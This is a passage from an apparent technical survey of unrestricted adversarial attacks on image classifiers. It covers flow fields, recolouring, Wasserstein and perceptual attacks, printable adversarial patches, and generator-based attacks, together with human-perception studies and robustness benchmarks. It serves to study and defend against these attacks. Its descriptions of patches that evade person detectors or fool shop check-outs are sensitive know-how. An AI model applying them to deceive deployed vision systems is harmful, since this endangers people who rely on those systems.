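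Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the images as well as the originals nearly solved the problem on MNIST. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the grid by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76% to 66%. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. It kept accuracy on unaltered photographs at 76%, but took about six times as long as ordinary training. In voting, the finished model classifies several randomly transformed copies of its input and returns the most common answer. Voting isn't reliable by itself. For example, it reduced the ordinary MNIST model's accuracy under the grid from 26% to 19%.

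### Bending the image

A rotation moves all pixels by one rule. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, an attack that moves each pixel separately. It learns a flow field, a pair of numbers (Δu, Δv) for every pixel position. To fill position (*u*, *v*) in the new image, it takes the colour at (*u* + Δu, *v* + Δv) in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four pixels around it, giving more weight to the nearer ones. If Δu is 0.3 and Δv is 0, the new pixel is 70% of the old one and 30% of the next pixel in the *u* direction. The averaging makes the new image change smoothly with the flow, so a gradient search can be used to find the flow.

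A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 positions and therefore 2,048 flow settings. Xiao and colleagues put no hard limit on them. They minimised a sum of two terms,

$$L_{adv}(x, f) + \tau\, L_{flow}(f)$$

where *L*<sub>adv</sub> falls as the model moves towards the attacker's chosen label, and *L*<sub>flow</sub> adds up how much the movement differs between neighbouring pixels. The constant τ, set to 0.05, fixes the balance. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that uses past gradients to estimate how the surface curves. Sliding the whole image by one pixel costs nothing under *L*<sub>flow</sub>, because every pixel moves the same way, while the same slide is enormous in every L*p* norm.

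The attack made undefended models give the chosen wrong label on at least 99.95% of MNIST images and about 99% of CIFAR-10 images. Most of the movement was along the edges of objects. Against MNIST models trained on PGD examples, stAdv succeeded on 28% to 50% of images, while two attacks that change pixel values directly succeeded on 1% to 9%. This comparison somewhat favours stAdv, because a soft penalty rather than a fixed limit restricted how far it moved pixels, and the models had been trained against direct changes to pixel values.

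Xiao and colleagues also tested blurring, which averages each pixel with its neighbours before classification. Blurring restored the right label on about half of the CIFAR-10 images. When they attacked the network with the blur included, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

Later attacks mostly varied where the flow acts. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) describes a single flow field that an attacker can apply to any image, whereas stAdv has to compute a new one for each. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) applies a flow to an image's colour information. *SSTA* (2023) confines the flow to a mask around the most prominent part of the image.

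*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) combined a flow field with an affine transformation, a six-number rule that covers rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. Sun and colleagues observed that a flow attack mostly rearranges small regions, while a rotation changes the position of the whole shape. Searching over both at once gave a much smoother loss surface than Engstrom and colleagues had found for rotation and shift alone, and ordinary PGD steps could be used. The evidence for smoothness is a set of plots, which can't show that the search reaches the worst case.

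Sun and colleagues also found that as they used more PGD steps in L-infinity training, accuracy under flow attacks rose steadily on all three of their datasets, while accuracy under rotation and shift tended to fall. They linked this to the PGD-trained models' reliance on the outlines of objects, which they saw in maps of the pixels that most influenced the output. Models trained against rotation and shift relied on pixels spread more evenly over the image.

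### Recolouring the image

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes an attack that recolours a whole image with one function *f*, so that a pixel of colour *c* becomes *f*(*c*) wherever it is. If the attack could recolour each pixel separately, it would be an ordinary perturbation with a bigger budget. Because pixels that matched before still match afterwards, outlines and shading stay in place, and the attacker can make larger changes before anyone notices.

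Their attack, ReColorAdv, works in five steps:

1. Treat each colour as a point in a three-dimensional space, such as one with axes for red, green and blue.
2. Lay a grid of points over that space and give each grid point a new colour. These new colours are the settings.
3. For a colour between grid points, take a weighted average from the eight corners of the small cube around it.
4. Limit how far any grid point's colour can move, and add a penalty when neighbouring grid points move in different directions.
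5. Search for the best settings with PGD and the Adam optimiser, for up to 300 steps.

In red-green-blue space, Laidlaw and Feizi allowed each channel to change by 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 intensity levels, three times the usual L-infinity budget. Their attack was stronger and its changes less visible in CIELUV, a colour space built so that distance roughly matches how different two colours look. There they used a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 points, coarser along the brightness axis because a finer one let the attack turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

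ReColorAdv reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. Accuracy still fell to 4.1% with every picture converted to greyscale first. The attack can change brightness as well as hue, and the conversion preserves brightness.

Laidlaw and Feizi also proved that a recolouring and a small L-infinity perturbation can together produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, an attacker might be allowed to darken or lighten a whole picture by up to 20% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. If the picture has two grey pixels, both 0.5, they can darken both to 0.40 and then raise the first to 0.43. The L-infinity perturbation can't do this alone because going from 0.5 to 0.40 exceeds the 0.03 limit, and the darkening can't because it leaves equal pixels equal.

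The experiments showed the same effect. In the table, "flow" is stAdv and "noise" is an L-infinity attack at 8/255.

| Model's training (CIFAR-10) | Unaltered | Noise | Recolouring | Flow | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Against noise | 84.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Against recolouring | 88.7% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
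| Against all three | 88.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

Training against noise gave some protection against recolouring, which Laidlaw and Feizi attribute to the fact that both attacks change pixels in place. Training against recolouring gave little protection against other attacks.

Other colour attacks rely on what things usually look like. The oldest, from Hosseini and Poovendran in 2018, shifts an image's hue and saturation but not its brightness component, so it can produce a blue dog. ColorFool (2019) recolours each region separately, keeps its colours within a range that is natural for that type of region, and does not recolour people. Natural Color Fool (2022) takes each region's colours from a collection of real scenes.

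### Do people notice?

Without a norm limit on the changes, researchers have to ask people whether an altered picture still looks realistic. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 crowd workers an original photograph beside its warped copy for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the warped copy 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Colour attacks have done worse in a stricter test. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) had 346 people each rate 50 real and 50 attacked photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks were Hosseini and Poovendran's method, Natural Color Fool, a third colour attack called cAdv, and three that use image generators. All of them targeted a model adversarially trained at L-infinity 4/255, so each had to make changes larger than that budget allows.

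Fazlija and colleagues required positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures lay within 0.2 points of each other, because a study that finds no significant difference may simply have too few participants. None of the six attacks met that standard. The test was stricter than everyday viewing, because the participants had seen examples of edited pictures and were looking for more. A visible tint would not matter to an attacker who only needs to preserve the content, as with the boxing pirate.

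### Charging for moved brightness

Rotation, flow and recolouring each allow only one kind of change. The Wasserstein distance covers many kinds with a single number, as an L*p* norm does, but it charges for moving brightness around the image. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, introduced it as a limit for attackers. They treat an image as a pile of brightness that adds up to 1. The distance between two images is the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

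$$d_W(x, y) = \min_{\Pi} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij}$$

Here Π<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of brightness moved from pixel *i* to pixel *j*, and *C*<sub>ij</sub> is how far apart those pixels are. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its brightness in *x*, and the amounts arriving must add up to its brightness in *y*. A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two.

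In one colour channel of the striped image, the one-pixel shift moves all the brightness by one pixel, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 1. Fading the stripes to mid-grey moves half the brightness by one pixel, which gives 0.5. On stripes this fine, the shift is therefore larger than the fade in Wasserstein distance, as it is in L2. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, the Wasserstein distance is still 1 for the shift but 4 for the fade, because the brightness has to move further. In L-infinity, the fade is still half the size of the shift.

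The attack is PGD with a new projection step. Projecting exactly onto a Wasserstein ball means solving an optimisation problem with a variable for every pair of pixels, which is too slow to repeat hundreds of times. Wong and colleagues solved an approximate version by Sinkhorn iteration, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the table of movements until they sum to the required totals. They also let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. Their attack cut a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at radius 0.1, and adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack to 76%.

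That 76% didn't hold up, because Hu and colleagues found that Wong and colleagues' attack often used less than half of its allowed budget. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also reports that the attack's approximate projection returned images much closer to the original than the limit required. Hu and colleagues took larger steps and followed the gradient itself rather than only its sign. Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model, tested at a radius of about 0.26, kept 91% accuracy under the old attack and 8% under the new one. In a matching comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81% under the old attack and 9% under the new one.

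The definition also had a flaw. It rescales every image so that its pixel values sum to 1, so darkening a whole image evenly is a change of Wasserstein distance zero. When Hu and colleagues divided the brightness of every MNIST test image by 30, the supposedly robust model misclassified 86% of them. Their corrected definition requires the altered image to keep its total brightness and its pixel values to stay within the valid range.

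The hope had been that robustness in a Wasserstein ball would carry over to real shifts, rotations and blurs. Hu and colleagues tested this with a model trained against their stronger attack:

| Change | Ordinary model | Wasserstein-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shift of 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% |
| MNIST, shift of 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation of 20° | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, blur 3 pixels wide | 35.1% | 69.5% |

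Adversarial training helped clearly only with blur on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues think this is mainly because it doesn't yet protect a large enough radius. A shift of 5% on MNIST already has a Wasserstein distance of about 1.0, four times the radius at which the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' model collapsed. A 5 × 5 neighbourhood also can't represent a shift of more than two pixels.

Robustness to Wasserstein attacks is even harder to certify. Many certification methods give each pixel a range of possible values and track those ranges through the network. But even within a small Wasserstein ball, an attacker can move all of a pixel's intensity into its neighbours, or fill the pixel from them. Every pixel's range then runs from its minimum to its maximum, which makes the guarantee useless.

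### Distance inside a neural network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, kept the idea of a ball but moved it out of pixel space. They used LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two pictures. Both pictures go through an image classifier, and at each layer and position the responses are rescaled to length 1, so that only their pattern counts. After a correction for layer size, all of these numbers form one long list φ(*x*), and the distance is

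$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

An attacker may submit any image within a chosen distance of the original. No simple formula projects onto this set, since its shape depends on the network. Laidlaw and colleagues adapted PGD by solving for each step and each projection approximately. Their stronger attack drops the hard limit during the search and charges for breaking it:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x', x) - \varepsilon\big)$$

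The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an image that fools the model and stays within the limit.

On CIFAR-10, this perceptual attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained against L-infinity noise to 0.0%, although the model kept 49.0% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the perceptual attack also succeeded on nearly every image that an L2 or flow attack could turn into an adversarial example. Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster version of the attack for adversarial training, which gave some protection against attacks not used in training.

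How much these results matter depends on whether LPIPS matches what people see. Laidlaw and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of pictures, one second each, and asked whether the two were the same. The pairs covered seven attacks at three strengths each, including noise, flow, recolouring and distortion through JPEG compression. The share of people who saw a difference correlated more closely with LPIPS (0.94, where 1 is perfect) than with L2.

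This correlation compares 21 group averages, so it supports using LPIPS to set fair budgets across attacks. It doesn't show that LPIPS is accurate on individual pictures, where an attacker would exploit its errors. Fazlija and colleagues, citing later work, say that such automated measures predict human judgement poorly. LPIPS is also a neural network, so it has the weakness that Mangal and colleagues pointed out in learned similarity measures.

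## How can an attacker build a misleading image instead of nudging one?

Rotations, flows and recolourings all change an existing picture but keep its content visible. An attacker can also cover part of the picture with something else, or use an image generator to make a new one. The less of the original remains, the less anyone can assume about the true label, so people have to check what the result shows.

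### A sticker that works on any scene

A norm-bounded attack spreads faint changes over a whole image, and the attacker usually has to compute them again for each image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead let the pixels in one small area take any value, left the rest of the image alone, and looked for a single patch that would work on any scene. An attacker could then print the patch without knowing what the camera would see.

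To make the patch *p*, they repeated four steps:

1. Pick a random photograph *x*, a random location *l* in it, and a random rotation and scale *t*.
2. Paste the patch there, which gives the image *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*).
3. Find the direction in which changing the patch's pixels raises the classifier's probability for the target label ŷ.
4. Move the patch's pixels in that direction, then draw a new photograph and placement.

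Over many draws, this maximises an average:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

A pattern that works in only one corner of one photograph scores badly on this average, so the search favours patterns that work almost anywhere.

In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch, printed as a sticker, beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that because training photographs often contain several objects but carry one label, a network learns to pick out the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. Pasting in an ordinary picture of a toaster was much less effective.

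A patch that must work on any image has to be far larger than a change tailored to one image. When the researchers tried their patch on a phone app whose model they couldn't inspect, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They could also disguise the patch, for instance as a tie-dye peace sign, and keep much of its effect. One version of the disguise keeps the patch within an L-infinity ball around a chosen design, instead of keeping the whole image within a ball around the original photograph.

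Other groups had already made physical objects that fool classifiers. Brown and colleagues cite a 3D-printed turtle that networks classified as a rifle, glasses frames that make a face recogniser identify the wearer as someone else, and posters and stickers that made models misclassify stop signs. Later work used patches against other systems. *DPatch* (2018) attacks object detectors, which locate and label the objects in an image. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) lists a T-shirt for evading person detectors and camouflage against detection from the air, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a patch that attacks automatic shop check-outs.

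A patch beside a road affects every vehicle that passes, so a test car sent ahead might reveal it. *TPatch* (2024) therefore introduces a patch that works only when triggered, which lets the attacker choose one victim.

These patches don't have to be invisible. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who do notice a strange sticker may take it for art.

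### Searching a generator

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) made images from scratch using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers *z*, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. Their GAN also takes a class label and includes an auxiliary classifier *c*, which learns to recognise the classes.

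Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a 3 that the target model *f* reads as an 8. They ask the generator *g* for a 3, start from a random code *z*⁰, and adjust *z* to make this sum small:

$$-\log f(8 \mid g(z,3)) \;+\; \lambda_1 \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(3 \mid g(z,3))$$

The first term falls as the target model assigns more probability to "8". The second penalizes moving any of the code's *m* numbers more than ε from its starting value, because otherwise every search might end at the same image. The third falls as the auxiliary classifier assigns more probability to "3". The second term is a soft distance limit, but it applies to the code, where a small change can alter the whole image.

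Song and colleagues give an idealised argument for why the search succeeds. If the model's score changes roughly linearly with the code, small shifts in all *m* numbers add up to a large change in the score, just as tiny changes to thousands of pixels do. Fawzi and colleagues prove a related theorem, covered later with the other impossibility results, that applies to every classifier of generated data.

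Five crowd workers each chose a label for every image or marked it as not legitimate, and the majority decided. On ordinary MNIST digits, this gave the right label 99.6% of the time. The last column below shows the share of images that people gave the intended label, counting only images that had already fooled the model.

| Model under attack | Success of norm-bounded attacks | Success of generated images |
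|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified defence | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, second certified defence | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA (faces labelled male or female), adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The certificates remain valid because they cover an L-infinity radius of 0.1 around existing images, and the generated images are new. The two columns also measure different things, since the norm-bounded attacks could aim for any wrong label, while the generated images in the last three rows had to produce a chosen one.

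Most of the images fooled only the model they were made for. An ordinary network of a different design correctly labelled 92.7% of the images built against Mądry and colleagues' network. Adding a little noise to the generated images lowered that to 73.8%. Later attackers didn't need the model's weights. For example, *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searches the latent code of StyleGAN2, which generates realistic high-resolution images, using only the target model's responses.

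### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models have since become the usual image generators. They start with pure noise and remove it gradually over many steps until a picture remains. The attacker can use the classifier's gradient during those steps, or beforehand to alter the starting code.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, use it during the steps. A CAPTCHA is a test that a website sets to keep out automated visitors, so here the website makes the misleading images and the bot's classifier is the target. Their basic method needs no source photograph:

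1. A language model expands a class name such as "goldfish" into a fuller description of a scene.
2. The diffusion model starts from noise and begins to remove it, guided by the description.
3. At each step, the classifier labels the current image. If it already gives the chosen wrong label, the process stops.
4. Otherwise, the method computes the gradient of the classifier's loss for that wrong label and shifts the latent code against it: *x*<sub>t−1</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub> − η∇ℓ(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>target</sub>), where η is the step size.
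5. The diffusion model continues from the shifted code.

The method shifts two linked codes and blends them after each step, which limits the errors that build up along the chain. The gradient step is much like the one in PGD, but the next round of noise removal then pulls the image back towards pictures that the generator can make, instead of returning it to the norm ball. A second version combines gradients from several models, and Du and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 99.4% against a model the attack had no access to.

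Fazlija and colleagues describe two other attacks that start from an existing photograph and alter its code. DiffAttack optimises the code directly and preserves the structure of the scene using the diffusion model's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to one another and to the text prompt. ACA converts the photograph into a latent code and moves that code in directions that raise the classifier's loss. Computing the exact gradient would require going back through every denoising step, so ACA approximates it.

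### Keeping the subject and changing the picture

AdvPP, a 2024 attack by Andi Zhang and two co-authors, treats the attack as drawing samples from a product of two probability distributions:

$$p_{adv}(x) \;\propto\; p_{vic}(x)\, p_{dis}(x), \qquad p_{vic}(x) \propto e^{-c\,\ell(x,\,y_{target})}$$

The first factor, *p*<sub>vic</sub>, is high where the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. The constant *c* sets how much this matters. The second, *p*<sub>dis</sub>, is high near the original image. If *p*<sub>dis</sub> is a bell curve around the original, this amounts to a penalty on squared L2 distance. AdvPP replaces the bell curve with a generative model tuned to the one image, so "near" can mean similar in content. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

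$$\nabla \log p_{adv}(x) = \nabla \log p_{dis}(x) - c\,\nabla \ell(x, y_{target})$$

A diffusion model supplies the first part, since its noise removal follows that direction, and the classifier supplies the second.

*Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula but makes *p*<sub>dis</sub> describe a subject, such as one particular corgi with long ears and a paler left cheek, in any pose or setting. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this action space is content-constrained, because the image must show the corgi but need not preserve any particular photograph of it. The researchers started with a handful of photographs of each of 26 animals, toys and household objects. For each subject, they tuned an image generator on the photographs, had GPT-4o write varied prompts, and generated 30 more pictures. They then trained a diffusion model on the enlarged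 set.

Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a wider *p*<sub>dis</sub> should help. Suppose it has the form *q*(*x*) ∝ exp(−β*D*(*x*, μ)), where *D* is the distance from a centre μ and a smaller β means a wider spread. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, then changes with β as follows:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta} KL(p_{vic}\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{vic}}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[D]$$

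Images that the classifier assigns to the target label typically lie farther from the subject than the subject's own pictures. The right-hand side is then positive, so lowering β brings the two distributions closer. The team also estimated a divergence for all 26 subjects and found it smaller for the whole subject than for a single photograph. That divergence is measured in the opposite direction, from *p*<sub>dis</sub> to *p*<sub>vic</sub>, so the result supports the idea but does not test the theorem.

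They aimed each subject at 30 wrong labels, producing 780 images per method. Five annotators judged whether each altered image still showed the same subject.

| Attack | Chosen wrong label from ResNet-50 | Judged the same item |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool (recolouring) | 1.2% | 18.6% |
| ACA | 6.0% | 28.1% |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| AdvPP (one photograph) | 59.2% | 80.4% |
| Concept-based, cautious selection | 97.8% | 96.5% |
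| Concept-based, aggressive selection | 97.8% | 88.1% |

For AdvPP and the concept-based attack, the researchers made ten candidates per image and kept one, either the one that only just fooled the model (cautious selection) or the one that fooled it most strongly (aggressive selection). With a single candidate, the concept-based attack succeeded 81.4% of the time, slightly less often than DiffAttack, and AdvPP succeeded 26.0% of the time. Describing a whole subject therefore worked much better than describing one photograph, but part of the lead over DiffAttack came from the extra tries. Few images transferred to other networks, where the target label was among the top five guesses for at most 11.5% of them.

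### When people misread the image too

If a generator asked for a 1 draws something that looks like a 7, a model that answers "7" is not mistaken. Attacks through generators are prone to producing such images because they search for images that the model labels differently from the intended label, and a badly drawn image easily meets that condition. People read only 48.3% of Song and colleagues' generated 1s as 1s in the test against one certified defence, and 57.3% in the test against the other. The auxiliary classifier is meant to prevent such cases, but *AT-GAN* (2019) argues that an image can satisfy it without looking realistic to a person.

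Song and colleagues' success rates already exclude the images that people rejected, so the objection doesn't invalidate their result. Even among the 1s, the model was wrong on about half. They also argue theoretically that most such disagreements are the model's fault, but that argument depends on strong assumptions, and the human votes are better evidence.

The objection is stronger against results that no human has checked. In the concept-based study, annotators judged that fewer than a fifth of the recoloured images and fewer than a third of ACA's showed the same item. Those figures come from the developers of a competing attack, and they overstate how often an image lost its label, because the same label can apply to a different item. A backpack that has turned bright red may no longer look like the same backpack, but it's still a backpack. Even so, an attack's success rate against a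 model doesn't measure how many of its images kept their meaning.

### How many altered images pass as real?

Fazlija and colleagues, whose human study found all six tested attacks noticeable, also proposed a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. It starts with an image *x* that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. A transformation that no L*p* limit on the pixels describes turns *x* into *x′*. Three conditions must then hold:

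- **Meaning:** the label that people most often give to *x′* is the one they most often give to *x*.
- **Success:** the model gives *x′* a different label from the one people give it.
- **Imperceptibility:** people's average rating of how real the altered images look is within a tolerance Δ of their average for the originals.

Song and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any realistic image that the model labels differently than people do. The stricter definition excludes images made from scratch, because they have no original to compare with. Its third condition also excludes an obvious sticker like the toaster patch, though the patch can still do harm where nobody is looking. Because that condition compares averages, researchers can test it for an attack as a whole but not for a single image.

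The researchers recruited people online and screened out anyone who failed a colour-vision test or couldn't spot edited images in practice pairs. They also excluded people who failed hidden attention checks. Of 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained. Each participant saw a random mix of real and altered photographs rather than matched pairs, so they had to judge each picture on its own.

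The published results are average ratings on the study's scale of −2 to +2, rather than a count of images that passed as untouched.

| Attack | Fooled the model | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv (recolouring) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
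| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Participants tended to judge images from every attack as modified. The attack that fooled the model most often produced the least realistic images, while the most realistic-looking attack rarely succeeded. AdvPP's images also made people more suspicious of the genuine photographs, which they rated lower than participants in the other experiments did. Automated quality scores were a poor substitute for these judgements because, taken together, they ranked Natural Color Fool first.

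The attacks had to beat an adversarially trained model, so the averages may be worse for the attacker than they would be against an undefended system.

### The contest that stopped at the warm-up

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues at Google Brain and OpenAI tried to make unrestricted attacks measurable through a contest with prize money. The task was to tell whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle, which people find trivial. A model could decline to answer, but on a private set of clean images it had to answer at least 80% and get all of those right.

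Attackers would have the model's code and weights and could submit any image. An image would break a defence only if every human judge agreed on what it showed and the model confidently gave the other answer. Requiring unanimity dealt with misread images by excluding ambiguous ones. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks: small L-infinity changes, small L2 changes, and the grid of rotations and shifts from Engstrom and colleagues. They expected some entries to be tailored to these attacks and useless against others. On the leaderboard on the contest's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an undefended network scores 1.6% against the L-infinity attack, and a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scores 100% against all three. These scores cover only the 80% of images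 on which each model was most confident.

In April 2020, the organisers were checking that entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a status note preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. They apparently never launched it. The code last changed in September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, shows nothing newer.

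*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a completed contest in which about a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool models they couldn't see. In the final, an image scored points only if it fooled the model and most of five judges agreed that its meaning hadn't changed. Better-looking images scored more. The rules set no norm limit, yet the winning team used L-infinity attacks. For each photograph, it tried limits from 4 to 64 intensity levels and stopped at the smallest that fooled a set of stand-in models.

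## Why do defences trained for one norm fail against other attacks?

Models trained to resist small L-infinity changes did badly against several attacks outside the ball, including rotations, flow fields and edits to background pixels. This is partly because the training objective counts only perturbations in the allowed set *S*. Two models can have the same training loss but behave very differently just outside the ball, and nothing in the training procedure favours the one that behaves better there.

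Some robustness usually carries over to other attacks, because a network's output rarely changes abruptly at the edge of the norm ball used in training. How much carries over depends on how the model became robust.

### Balls that stick out of one another

A model that is robust throughout one ball is also robust in any ball inside it, but none of the standard balls contains another. The table shows the largest changes an attacker can make to a CIFAR-10 image under three budgets, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Scionis and colleagues use the L1 budget of 12.

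| Budget | Largest change to one value | Greatest L2 length | Greatest total change (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28 |
| L1, 12 | 1 | 3.5 | 12 |

The L-infinity attacker can make by far the largest total change but can't move any value by more than eight intensity levels. The L1 attacker can push 12 of the 3,072 values all the way from 0 to 1, a change that never occurs in L-infinity training. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the L-infinity ball has a radius of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget.

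### A shortcut on MNIST

A model can become robust through a trick that works only in its training ball. Suppose a network's first step sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. The usual L-infinity budget on MNIST is 0.3, so an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7. The threshold undoes both changes. Most MNIST pixels are nearly pure black or white, which leaves the attacker only the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. The model has become much more robust without learning anything new about the shapes of digits.

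Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST network had learned filters that roughly threshold pixel values. An attacker who can brighten a black pixel by 0.6 gets past such a threshold.

Thresholding doesn't work on colour photographs, because their pixel values fill the whole range. For these images, the evidence that defences overfit to one norm comes mainly from test scores, and nobody has identified a mechanism as simple as a threshold.

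### An L1 attack on the MNIST model

Mądry's laboratory invited outsiders to attack its MNIST model, on condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that condition. They used an existing attack called EAD, which looks for an image *x′* that minimises

$$c \cdot f(x', t) + \beta \|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

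Here *f* falls as the model's score for a wrong label *t* rises relative to its other scores, and stops falling once *t* leads by a margin κ. The constants *c* and β set the balance between the terms. The squared L2 term barely penalises tiny changes, so by itself it lets the attack make them everywhere. The L1 term penalises every unit of change equally, which pushes most pixels' changes to exactly zero and leaves a few large ones.

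Sharma and Chen didn't use the defended model to build their images. They attacked three undefended networks of the same design together, then checked whether the results also fooled the defended one. A larger κ makes such a transfer more likely but distorts the image more. These are the results on 1,000 test images when any wrong label counted, with distortions averaged over the successful images:

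| Attack | Success | Total change (L1) | L2 length | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with its budget raised to 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| L2 term only, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |

An L-infinity attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an L1 norm of 235 and an L2 norm of 8.4. EAD at κ = 30 fooled the model on 94.5% of images with perturbations about a seventh as large in L1 and half as large in L2. In both norms, these perturbations were smaller than the largest ones the model was trained to withstand. They fell outside the training ball only because they changed a few pixels by nearly the full pixel range.

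Sharma and Chen also argued that their images looked much less distorted than PGD's. Their evidence was sample pictures at κ = 10, where EAD succeeded only 39.9% of the time, and they used no human raters. They therefore showed more convincingly that the model fails than that people wouldn't notice the changes.

They also tried enlarging the training ball. With a budget of 0.3, the retrained model reached 98.2% accuracy on unaltered digits and 91.1% under attack. With any budget from 0.4 to 1.0, accuracy was about 11%, about the same as guessing. At 0.5 and above, failure is inevitable because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. At 0.4, a threshold would still separate black pixels from white ones, so the failure there probably reflects the difficulty of training.

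### Testing against attacks the defender hasn't seen

A defender can always retrain against the latest attack, but attackers change their methods too. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation. The researchers built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from six attacks that defenders are not supposed to use in training. One is an L1 attack. The other five change images in less familiar ways:

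- **Elastic** warps the image with a flow field, as stAdv does, but smooths the field so that it suits larger images.
- **JPEG** converts blocks of the image into frequencies, as the JPEG file format does, perturbs those within an L-infinity limit and converts them back.
- **Fog** adjusts the settings of a computer-graphics method for drawing fog.
- **Snow** places snowflakes at random and adjusts their brightness and direction.
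- **Gabor** covers the image with a type of striped noise and adjusts features such as the angle of the stripes.

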